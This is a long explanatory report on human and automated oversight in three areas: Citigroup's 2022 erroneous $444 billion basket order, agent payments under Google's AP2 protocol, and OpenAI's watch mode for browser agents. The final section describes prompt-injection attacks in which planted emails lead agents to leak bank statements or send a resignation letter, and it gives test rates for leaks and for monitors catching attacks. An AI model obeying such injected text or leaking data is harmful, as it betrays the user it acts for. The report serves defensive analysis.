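At Citigroup, a person made the original mistake. Two British regulators later fined the bank's London subsidiary, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the incident.

It was a public holiday in Britain, but most exchanges in continental Europe were open. A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, each worth about $7,684, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

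 The figure belonged in a different field, the one for the basket's value in dollars.

A missing data feed then hid the error. The field the trader checked should have multiplied the number of units by the index price. Without the feed, it used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million.

At 8:56 the order system showed 711 warnings in one pop-up, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader chose "Override soft warnings". One warning should have given the basket's total value, but it showed only that the system couldn't find the figure. A final confirmation window did show the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

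| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the execution system after selling began | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

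Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket's value. The soft warnings and the confirmation window relied on the trader's judgement and stopped none of it.

The hard blocks let so much through because Citigroup had set them loosely. The limit for each stock was $2 billion, while the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion. In the intended basket, it would have been about $166,000. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the value of whole baskets since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole mistaken basket, even with a limit almost 70 times the size of the intended basket.

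Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and didn't review it until after the error. Within two weeks, the bank had restored the 5% threshold, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and added the missing basket limit in London.

### How the monitors missed it

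Two teams should have noticed the mistaken orders. The desk that normally monitored them was on scheduled leave, and at 8:48 it handed over to a desk that mainly served external clients. Eight minutes later, the covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds about unusually large orders, and it escalated none of them. As share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out what was happening.

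According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the other team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 9:07 while looking at a risk screen for another reason. The screen should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

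Better monitoring would have reduced the loss, but the basket limit would have prevented it entirely and cost almost nothing to run. All 284 alerts had appeared by 8:56:46. If a monitor had called the trader and the trader had cancelled by 9:00, the algorithm would have traded for a little over three minutes instead of nearly 14. Assuming losses built up steadily, Citigroup would have lost about $12 million instead of $48 million. The FCA found that the monitoring desk was understaffed and that one post had been vacant for a year.

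The trader had time to intervene only because the algorithm was slow. It was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader stopped it. Knight's router did not spread out its orders this way. A firm can therefore give its monitors more time to intervene by limiting how fast an algorithm may trade.

Citigroup's error also shows how a person can help when the limits fail. If the trader had left for the day after clicking "OK", $24.6 billion of shares would still have been on sale, and the monitors might not have found the cause for another 20 minutes or more.

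The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of continental European shares within five minutes. Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) repeats a Bloomberg report that the fall wiped €300 billion off share values at one point. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

### Longer trading hours and staffing

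Article 16 requires monitoring for as long as a firm sends orders, so the cost rises with its trading hours. Large European stock exchanges are open for about eight and a half hours a day. The rulebook of Bitnomial, an American futures exchange, sets standard hours of 7 p.m. to 4 p.m. the next day, or 21 hours a day. Many cryptocurrency markets never close.

The table assumes that each employee works an average of 35 hours a week, after allowing for holidays and sickness, and that the firm trades whenever the market is open. The last column assumes one trader and one independent monitor on duty at all times, as a small firm might arrange under Article 16.

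| Market | Hours a week | People for one post | People for both posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical European stock exchange | 42.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Futures exchange open 21 hours, five days a week | 105 | 3 | 6 |
| Market that never closes | 168 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

A big bank can pass monitoring between London, New York and Asia so that nobody has to work at night. A small firm in one city would need night shifts, when few orders arrive and the monitor is likely to be tired.

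Longer hours also mean more handovers. Citigroup's monitoring failed eight minutes after a handover, when the people on duty were less familiar with the orders they were covering. The same could easily happen at a firm that formally complied with Article 16 by giving an extra screen to whoever was already working at that hour.

The firm could instead stop its algorithms when qualified staff go home. It would lose some trading and might be unable to adjust its positions if news broke overnight. This is probably a small loss for a firm that trades European shares on behalf of clients, but it would rule out much of the business of a firm that offers prices around the clock.

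### What the rules cost small firms

MiFID II is the EU law under which the algorithmic trading rules were made. Culley's *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on 2021 interviews with 19 people, including 13 who held senior posts at investment firms and three regulators. The interviewees came from Culley's professional network, so their views may not be typical, but anonymity allowed them to be fairly frank.

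Most of the firms had tried to comply and broadly supported the aims of the rules. Smaller firms struggled to find people for the work. Their compliance staff also had to handle complaints and check advertising, and many couldn't read code. Firms complained about the price of market data, which their surveillance software needs, and one interviewee thought brokers cut corners to save on it. Another wondered whether shareholders would decide that "returns are not really worth the risk".

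As an invented example, suppose a brokerage has annual revenue of £2 million and each independent monitor costs £100,000 a year, including overheads. Covering European stock exchange hours would take 1.2 people and cost £120,000, which is 6% of the brokerage's revenue but a tiny share of a large bank's. If the brokerage traded on an exchange open 21 hours a day, the cost would rise to £300,000, or 15% of its revenue.

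If small firms leave the market, the remaining ones handle more of the trading, and an error at any of them does more damage. Culley makes a similar argument and recommends lighter requirements for firms that use algorithms only to carry out orders, especially if they don't use machine learning.

The rules already allow some savings. ESMA accepts that the resources a firm devotes to monitoring may depend on its type of trading, and Article 16 lets an outside company act as the independent monitor. One company could watch 20 small brokers for much less than 20 employees would cost. But it would have the same difficulty as Waymo's remote assistants, because a market crash could set off alerts at all 20 firms at once.

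The interviewees were also sceptical about real-time monitoring. A surveillance specialist at a software company preferred to examine trades the next day, when it was clear how the price had moved afterwards. Another interviewee described his firm's real-time system as "quite a crude surveillance tool". One firm had slowed some of its algorithms to avoid the more onerous requirements.

These views are weaker evidence against Article 16 than they appear. The specialist was discussing how to detect market manipulation, where a suspicious pattern often becomes clear only later, but a review the next day can't stop an algorithm that is losing $10 million a minute. If the firm that slowed its algorithms gave people more time to correct mistakes, the rule may have made it safer in a way that monitoring alone wouldn't have.

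### Whether somebody should always be watching

A firm that sends faulty orders harms other people too. Knight's trades accounted for more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and some investors got worse prices as a result. Completed trades are also hard to undo, harder than many purchases an agent makes for an absent consumer, because the buyers have usually acted in good faith and may already have resold the shares. These losses to outsiders justify some regulation, but they don't show whether a firm should spend money on people to monitor its algorithms or on better limits.

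Limits easily catch very large errors. Citigroup's order was more than 7,000 times too big, and even a loose limit on the whole basket would have caught it. Limits are much worse at catching an order that is only twice the right size, because the firm sometimes sends legitimate orders that large. A trader who knows what the client wanted might notice the error, and so might a program that compares the order with the client's request, if the request is machine-readable.

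Limits also go out of date, and traders have reasons to loosen them. The interviewees had few complaints about automatic limits, and Culley suggests this may be because firms set them so generously that they rarely got in the way. The PRA found that some of Citigroup's traders had changed one maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the approval the bank's policy required. An independent person should control such settings, but can do so during office hours without watching every trade.

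Monitors can make errors worse, as Knight's staff did. The PRA describes a smaller example at Citigroup in May 2018, when a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted an order for 2 million shares without a price limit. The desk didn't see the matching sale until the closing auction was over. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

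There is no good comparison of firms with and without continuous monitoring. Knight and Citigroup are well documented because their errors were costly, while regulators' notices rarely mention a monitor who stops a mistaken order after ten seconds. The two cases therefore probably understate how often monitors succeed. They are better evidence about handling very large, fast errors, for which automatic limits were clearly the better protection.

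Somebody must still take over once the software has stopped. Knight needed people to decide how to get rid of billions of dollars of unwanted shares, and an exchange that sees strange orders needs somebody to call. Both tasks can usually wait a few minutes, so they are a stronger reason to keep one person reachable than to have two people watching throughout.

Regulators could have the software pause a strategy if nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a minute. The strategy would stay paused until a designated person restarted it, as already happens when the throttle stops a strategy after too many executions. At Citigroup, this would have stopped the selling just before 8:58 and, assuming a steady rate, limited the bank's loss to about $4 million. Some pauses would be unnecessary, and some could leave a firm's position only partly protected. If many firms paused in a falling market,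 the loss of buyers could deepen the fall. Regulators would need to test the idea before requiring it.

With that fallback and tight hard blocks, a small broker whose algorithms only spread clients' orders over the day could reasonably have a risk controller on call instead of at a screen. A firm that trades thousands of times a second across many markets should keep people present, because its mistakes can affect so many others and it can afford the staff. It should still assume that nobody will be able to act in the first few seconds of any fault, and set its limits so that it can bear the losses from those seconds.

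## Payments an agent makes while the buyer is away

A fan who wants an agent to buy concert tickets at midnight can either stay up to approve the purchase or rely on limits she set before going to bed. Online payment systems are mostly designed for a buyer who is present. Her click on "buy" shows that she agrees to the purchase at that price, and her bank may also ask her to prove that the card is hers. If an agent clicks instead, the seller can't easily tell whether she wanted the purchase.

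### How older systems handle an absent payer

Companies have charged absent customers for decades. A gym charges its members' cards every month, and a hotel may charge for the minibar after a guest has left. The card industry calls these merchant-initiated transactions. The customer agrees once, and the merchant sends each charge without asking again.

European law treats the first agreement and the later charges differently. When a payer starts an electronic payment, the bank must normally apply "strong customer authentication". She proves who she is in two of three ways: with something she knows, such as a PIN, something she has, such as her phone, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the bank must also tie her approval to the exact amount and payee. The main exceptions are:

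- payments of up to €30, within a running limit of €100 or five payments;
- repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee;
- payments to anyone on a list of trusted payees that she keeps with her bank;
- payments of up to €500 that look low-risk, if the payment provider's fraud rate is low enough.

Charges that the merchant starts fall outside the requirement, as long as the customer authenticated herself when she set up the arrangement online.

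Payment systems protect an absent payer largely by letting her reverse or stop a payment. In the EU, she can reclaim a direct debit in euros within eight weeks without giving a reason. She can also reclaim a card charge if she never agreed to an exact amount and the merchant took more than she could reasonably have expected. In the United States, she can stop a regular withdrawal from her bank account by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. With these protections, a payment takes days or weeks, instead of seconds, to cause irreversible harm.

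A payment permission that never expires can cost an absent buyer money even if the merchant charges exactly what the buyer agreed to. The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied ten subscription services and found that cancellations jumped in months when a customer's card was replaced, which forced the customer to decide whether to continue. They estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

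An agent's purchase is hard to classify under the European payment rules. It looks like a payment that the payer starts, because the agent acts for her. But if she gives her approval at 6 p.m. and the agent buys at midnight, nobody knows the exact amount when she approves it.

### What the buyer signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, is meant to make purchases by AI agents verifiable. Version 0.2 has two modes, "human present" and "human not present". In the first, the buyer approves the finished cart. In the second, she approves a set of limits, and the agent can later complete any purchase that fits them. A buyer counts as "not present" if the agent can buy without asking her, whether she is asleep or would answer her phone within a minute.

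In both modes, the buyer gives permission through *mandates*, digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may spend and from which card or account, and goes to the company that holds the payment details, such as a digital wallet. A mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it is tied to a particular cart.

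The buyer gives her consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. An agent that controlled the consent screen could show the buyer $400 while she signed for $4,000. The company that supplies the agent may still own the screen, and may also hold the signing key. If it does, merchants have to trust the company to keep the key away from its agent.

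An open mandate also includes the public key of the one agent allowed to use it. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates with its matching secret key and sends them with the buyer's open ones. A thief who copied the open mandate couldn't use it without the agent's secret key.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time for the task. The sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. But expiry is not required, and a buyer can let an agent reuse a payment mandate every month, with no required limit on the number of payments. Buyers could forget about these payments, as they do with subscriptions.

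The merchant checks that the items and quantities are within the limits, and the wallet and any card network involved check the price and payee. The agent doesn't make these decisions. The companies that do must run the checks in ordinary code and refuse any purchase with a limit they don't recognise. These checks resemble the hard blocks on trading orders, except that other companies carry them out.

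Under AP2, an agent that has presented one open mandate may not present another until it has received a signed rejection of the first. This rule is meant to stop the agent from using the same permission to buy from two sellers. But the agent is mainly responsible for following it, even though AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. The documentation suggests that ordinary code should check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Wallets and networks may also reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

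### Buying two concert tickets at midnight

Suppose the fan wants two lower-tier tickets from the venue's box office for no more than $400 in total. The sale opens at midnight, and she wants the agent to give up at 12:30 a.m. AP2 would express her wishes like this:

| What she wants | Limit in the mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | A list of acceptable product numbers | Box office |
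| Two tickets | A quantity of 2 | Box office |
| Official tickets only | A list of allowed sellers | Box office and wallet |
| No more than $400 | A maximum amount | Wallet and card network |
| Nothing after 12:30 a.m. | An expiry time | Everyone who receives a mandate |

The documentation defines the price cap in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it writes a total budget as 1000.00. A developer who confused cents with dollars could turn a $400 cap into a $40,000 one, much as Citigroup's trader entered a value in the field for units.

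Seat class is harder to restrict because AP2 has no ready-made limit for it. If the box office publishes a separate product number for lower-tier tickets before the sale, the agent can list that number. Otherwise someone has to define a new type of limit, and any box office that doesn't recognise it must refuse the sale. AP2's own examples include a buyer who wants to be close to the main stage, which none of its ready-made limits can express.

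With the human present, the purchase goes like this:

1. At midnight the agent fills a cart, and the box office signs it to confirm the contents and price.
2. The fan's phone shows two lower-tier tickets for $372, and she approves them with her fingerprint.
3. The wallet checks her approval and issues a payment token, a substitute for her card number that works only for this purchase.
4. The box office checks that she approved the cart it offered, then takes the payment.

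With the human not present, she does her part before the sale:

1. At 6 p.m. the agent tells her what it thinks she wants. She reads the limits on the trusted screen, approves them with her fingerprint and later goes to bed.
2. At midnight the agent fills a cart, and the box office signs it.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates and sends them with her open ones.
4. The wallet checks that $372 is below her cap and that the box office is on her list, then issues the token.
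5. The box office checks the ticket type and quantity, then takes the payment.

In the first mode, the tickets could sell out while she looks for her phone. In the second, nobody needs to wake her unless the box office can't tell whether the cart meets one of her limits. In that case, the box office can return an error and ask her to approve the cart herself. If she doesn't answer, the agent buys nothing, and she may miss out on the tickets.

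### A mistake the limits catch and one they miss

Suppose a web page tricks the agent into choosing a $1,900 hospitality package. The wallet compares the price with the buyer's $400 cap and does not issue a token, so the payment cannot go through. The same check would block the purchase if the agent had misread the price.

Suppose the agent buys two lower-tier tickets for $390, and the seats are 30 rows apart. The purchase passes every check. The fan wanted to sit with her friend but didn't think to say so, and AP2 has no ready-made limit that requires adjacent seats. If she had said that either lower-tier or standing tickets were fine, AP2's suggested checking method would even accept one of each.

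The buyer would probably have noticed the row numbers if she had been awake and the screen had shown them. But a buyer rushing to beat a countdown might approve a purchase without checking it, and Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on a far more obvious error.

AP2's documentation correctly describes the worst case as "strictly bounded", since she can lose at most $400. But if she can't return the tickets, that is nearly everything she meant to spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 midnight purchase in 50 goes wrong in this way, that each bad purchase wastes $400, and that she would catch 80% of them by staying up. By the earlier cost test, staying up is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $400, or $6.40, and most people would rather sleep. For a $4,000 holiday, the same calculation gives $64, and approving the purchase might take two minutes in the afternoon, so the agent should ask.

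A dishonest seller is a greater danger than a forgetful agent. To protect the buyer's privacy, the wallet receives the price and payee but doesn't need the contents of the cart, so the seller has to check that it is selling the right thing. A dishonest seller could skip that check and take any amount up to the buyer's cap. The signed records might help her get the money back later, but limiting the agent to a short list of sellers she trusts would protect her better. She loses that protection if she tells the agent to buy from whoever is cheapest.

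Agents also make poor choices without breaking any limits. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published tests of a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times more valuable to a seller than better quality. Newer models may do much better. But an agent that accepts the first adequate offer stays within its limits, so an absent buyer may never learn that a better one was available.

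### Who pays for a bad purchase

In the EU, who bears the loss from a disputed payment depends mainly on whether the buyer authorised it. If a thief uses her card, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She bears at most €50, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and usually nothing if the bank didn't require strong authentication.

If the $1,900 package had gone through, her signed cap would be strong evidence that she never authorised it. The separated seats are much harder to dispute, because she signed limits that allowed them. The refund for unexpectedly high card charges wouldn't help much either, because she could expect a $390 charge under a $400 cap. EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but not tickets for a leisure event on a fixed date.

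Under American law, liability also depends on authority. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A debit cardholder who gives the card to someone else is generally responsible for that person's payments until the cardholder tells the bank to stop them. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and courts might apply them differently to software. The sale itself would probably stand, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, lets software agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did.

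The buyer might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on that company's terms of service. AP2 doesn't assign liability, but its documentation says that a card network can compare the signed mandate with the disputed purchase. This comparison helps the fan dispute the $1,900 package, but it hurts her dispute over the separated seats because the seller can now prove what she allowed.

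Sellers could deal with many of these cases by letting absent buyers return tickets until, say, 10 a.m. the next day. A box office could resell tickets for a popular show within minutes, so most returns would cost it little. Touts would abuse free returns, but a 5% fee would discourage many of them, and the fan would lose $19.50 instead of $390.

### Who controls the protocol, and what the card networks are building

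Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop it further. The final standard could therefore differ from version 0.2. Nawrocki (2026) observes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field. The card networks have a stake too, since their rules decide many disputes between banks and merchants.

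The same group is working on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, explains that AP2 sets out how companies communicate a buyer's consent. He says Verifiable Intent gives them evidence of that consent by linking the buyer to a cryptographic key, often secured on her device.

The card networks' own schemes deal more with identifying the agent. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay accepts only registered agents, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants distinguish verified agents from other automated traffic. Birch points out that registration alone doesn't prove whom the agent is acting for or what that person authorised. Registration would keep out some impostors, but a registered agent could still make a purchase the buyer didn't want, such as seats 30 rows apart.

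EMVCo, which maintains chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. It includes a service for recording and retrieving what a consumer authorised before, during and after a payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Such a record could help a bank resolve a dispute without relying on the merchant's account.

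A merchant may not want to support several of these systems. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to make their systems work together. If they fail, the fan's agent may be able to buy only from sellers that use the same system, and she might give it broader permission just to get the tickets.

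### How many people buy this way, and how often it goes wrong

Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making purchases on participating European merchants' own websites, not just in test shops. More than 30 European card issuers, including Barclays and HSBC UK, have completed such payments, according to Retail Systems' *Visa takes agentic commerce live with European banks and merchants*. That count would include an issuer that had completed only one payment.

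Meta's personal agent, Muse, gives a better idea of demand. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in about six weeks. More than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and their average purchase was over $200. If he meant a quarter of everyone who had set it up, more than 2.5 million people shopped with it.

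In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment. Muse's early users are probably more willing than most.

None of these figures separates purchases the buyer approved at checkout from those an agent completed while she was away, so the second group could be large or tiny. When an agent finds a sofa and asks the buyer to approve the price, that purchase reveals little about what agents do in a buyer's absence.

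Existing fraud statistics don't measure what happens when buyers are absent. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, especially for cards. Card fraud was also about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required. This suggests that checking the payer's identity helps, although cross-border payments are riskier for other reasons too. "Card-not-present" fraud isn't a measure of buyer absence either, because the category covers most online shopping, including purchases by people at their keyboards.

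Strong authentication mostly stops strangers from using a card. It wouldn't stop a fan's own agent, acting with her permission, from buying bad seats, and fraud statistics wouldn't normally count that purchase. Disputes and returns are a better measure of bad purchases, though buyers won't report every disappointment.

PYMNTS reports that EMVCo may develop a marker showing that an agent took part in a payment. The marker should also record whether the buyer approved the final cart. Card networks could then compare dispute rates with and without approval for the same goods at similar prices. If approval made no difference for $50 purchases but halved disputes for $2,000 ones, wallet providers would have a good reason to request approval only for the expensive ones.

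## OpenAI's watch mode and the browser agents that followed

A $400 spending cap doesn't stop an agent from emailing a bank statement to a stranger. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use ordinary websites. Users had to watch it work on the most sensitive sites, a rule OpenAI called "watch mode". By August 2026, OpenAI's newer agents could work in a user's signed-in accounts after the user had walked away.

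### How watch mode worked

Operator used a remote browser. It looked at screenshots of each page, then clicked and typed much as a person would. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes four ways of keeping the user in control:

| Control | When it applied | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Entering passwords or payment details | Type them herself |
| Confirmation | Just before placing an order, sending an email or taking another significant action | Approve or refuse |
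| Watch mode | On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services | Supervise throughout |
| Refusal | Bank transfers and high-stakes decisions | Do the task without Operator |

Operator could compare shops for a pair of shoes while the user made lunch, then ask her to confirm the order. While tidying her inbox, it would pause if she left, even if it was only reading emails. OpenAI trained it to decline bank transfers whether or not she was watching.

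According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's risks and tests, the pause began when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page. She could resume the task when she returned. OpenAI didn't explain how the software measured inactivity or how long a user could be idle before it paused.

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and kept its watch mode rule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Keeping it on made sense because an agent that has read an inbox can leak its contents on the next site it visits. But the agent could also read email through a connector, a direct link to an app such as Gmail, and the rule as OpenAI described it covered only the visual browser.

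OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard against users who ask for harmful tasks. It can limit misuse even though the user is the one watching, because a spammer who has to watch each agent can't easily run hundreds of them.

### Hidden instructions and ordinary mistakes

Prompt injection works because a language model processes both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and can treat instructions in the page as if they came from the user. An attacker can plant such instructions in a review, an email or an invisible part of a page.

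OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer her overnight email. One message contains instructions from an attacker that trick the agent into finding her bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to invent attacks, try them on a simulated agent and improve them. One attack planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI then trained its agent against attacks like this, but doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully "solved".

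A person watching the agent might never see the hidden instructions, but she would almost certainly notice a resignation letter. OpenAI also designed its agents to ask for confirmation before sending email, which should have stopped the letter, but OpenAI's account of the demonstration doesn't mention a confirmation request.

An agent may leak data before it reaches a step that looks important enough to confirm, because a web page can record text as it is typed, before anyone presses a button. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) is sceptical of browser agents in general, and Willison had earlier described a test in which Operator leaked a private email address from a logged-in account. Such leaks are the best reason to watch an agent while it reads, instead of only approving what it sends.

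Agents also made mistakes when no one was attacking them. OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. A user could easily have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong food order. Three of those five involved email, which supports supervising agents when they use it, although five errors are too few to establish a rate.

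### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested how often Operator asked for confirmation on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories. It asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for an updated model in May, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. The ChatGPT agent system card later compared all three versions:

| What the model did in OpenAI's tests | Operator, January 2025 | Operator, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
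|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

OpenAI believes the 91% confirmation rate understates the true rate, and ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation at least 99.9% of the time before making payments, changing sharing permissions or sending high-stakes messages. The leak tests are more worrying, since the model failed a third of the hardest ones. But the tests used attacks that testers had found, and they excluded OpenAI's other defences, so they don't show how often ordinary users' data would leak.

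OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. That estimate holds only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If the agent asks 92% of the time and the user notices 60% of the mistakes it asks about, confirmations prevent about 55% of all mistakes. The test measured only how often the agent asked, not how often users noticed mistakes.

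None of these system cards measures watch mode separately. Operator's model was susceptible in 23% of 31 scenarios based on attacks that had worked on earlier models, and OpenAI judged only one of these failures truly concerning. A software monitor caught that one. OpenAI noted that watch mode covered it too, but nobody tested whether a person watching would have caught it.

The monitor is the main alternative to having a person watch the agent. It checked each screen and paused the agent if it detected a suspected attack. It caught 76 of 77 planted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about 1 in 300. But it had caught only 79% before OpenAI took a day to update it in response to newly discovered attacks. A person may therefore help most against attacks that are new to the monitor.

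OpenAI could test this by giving volunteers email accounts with planted attacks. It could ask some volunteers to watch the agent and others only to confirm important actions, then count how many attacks each group stopped.

### Whether an open tab shows attention

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with an agent that could use sites where the user was already signed in. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. The user had to keep the tab active.

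Soon after the launch, Willison tried this on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on an online banking site. Atlas kept working on both after he switched to another application. He tested only two sites, but the rule should most clearly have applied to the banking one.

Even a working version would show only that the page was open. The user could be reading her phone or talking to somebody behind her. A timer based on mouse movement would detect that a user had left the room, but it could also interrupt one who was watching closely without touching the mouse. OpenAI compared watching an agent to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car, but the Uber driver in Tempe was looking at a television programme while she sat in the driver's seat.

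OpenAI has since adopted a better check for payments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that its wallet for agents requires a Face ID check for every purchase. The check shows that the user is present for each purchase and lets her do something else the rest of the time, but it doesn't prove that she read the price. Before sending an email, the agent could ask her to pick the recipient from three names, which she couldn't do reliably without paying attention.

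### How OpenAI let the user leave

OpenAI had planned to loosen its supervision of the agent. It wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight the agent needed, and in the system card from the same day that it might revisit watch mode. The agent could already repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly, according to *ChatGPT agent*. But if a task scheduled for 7 a.m. opened the user's inbox in the visual browser while she was asleep, watch mode should have paused it.

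On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project and run scheduled tasks while the user is away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) also announced the end of Atlas. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and OpenAI directs its users to ChatGPT Work.

At first, the new agent's remote browser could use only public pages. It could continue in the background but couldn't sign in or pay, according to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On 25 August, OpenAI let it work on some signed-in sites so that users could "hand off a task and step away", as the *ChatGPT release notes* put it. In September the company added "dots", always-on agents that keep working between conversations. It made them available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, according to *Bringing dots to more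 people in ChatGPT*.

The later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* has no requirement to watch. The agent can continue after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone. It still needs her to:

- allow it to visit a new website, unless she has changed that setting;
- enter her password and any security code, though the site may then keep her signed in for later tasks;
- confirm payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial or legal commitment;
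- take over if it gets stuck.

Each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November for some American subscribers, also needs a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

The rules differ if the agent uses a connected app instead of a website. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every use to allowing all supported actions without prompts. OpenAI warns that the loosest setting carries elevated risk and doesn't offer it for every app. The protection on a user's inbox can therefore depend on whether the agent reaches it through an app or a website, although a wrongly sent email does the same damage either way.

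OpenAI now relies more on software to monitor agents. Its most advanced models review important actions in connected tools before they happen, partly to prevent leaks of sensitive information. This protects an absent user in a way watch mode couldn't, but OpenAI didn't report in its launch announcement how many bad actions the reviewer catches.

### When nobody answers

If the user is absent, the cloud browser pauses, which may delay a payment but doesn't count as approval. AP2 handles purchases that need fresh approval in much the same way.

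According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, ChatGPT agent had a different fallback in some cases. It could ask for feedback and carry on if the user gave none. That is reasonable if the question is whether to sort hotels by price or distance, but it would be dangerous if the agent misjudged which questions mattered.

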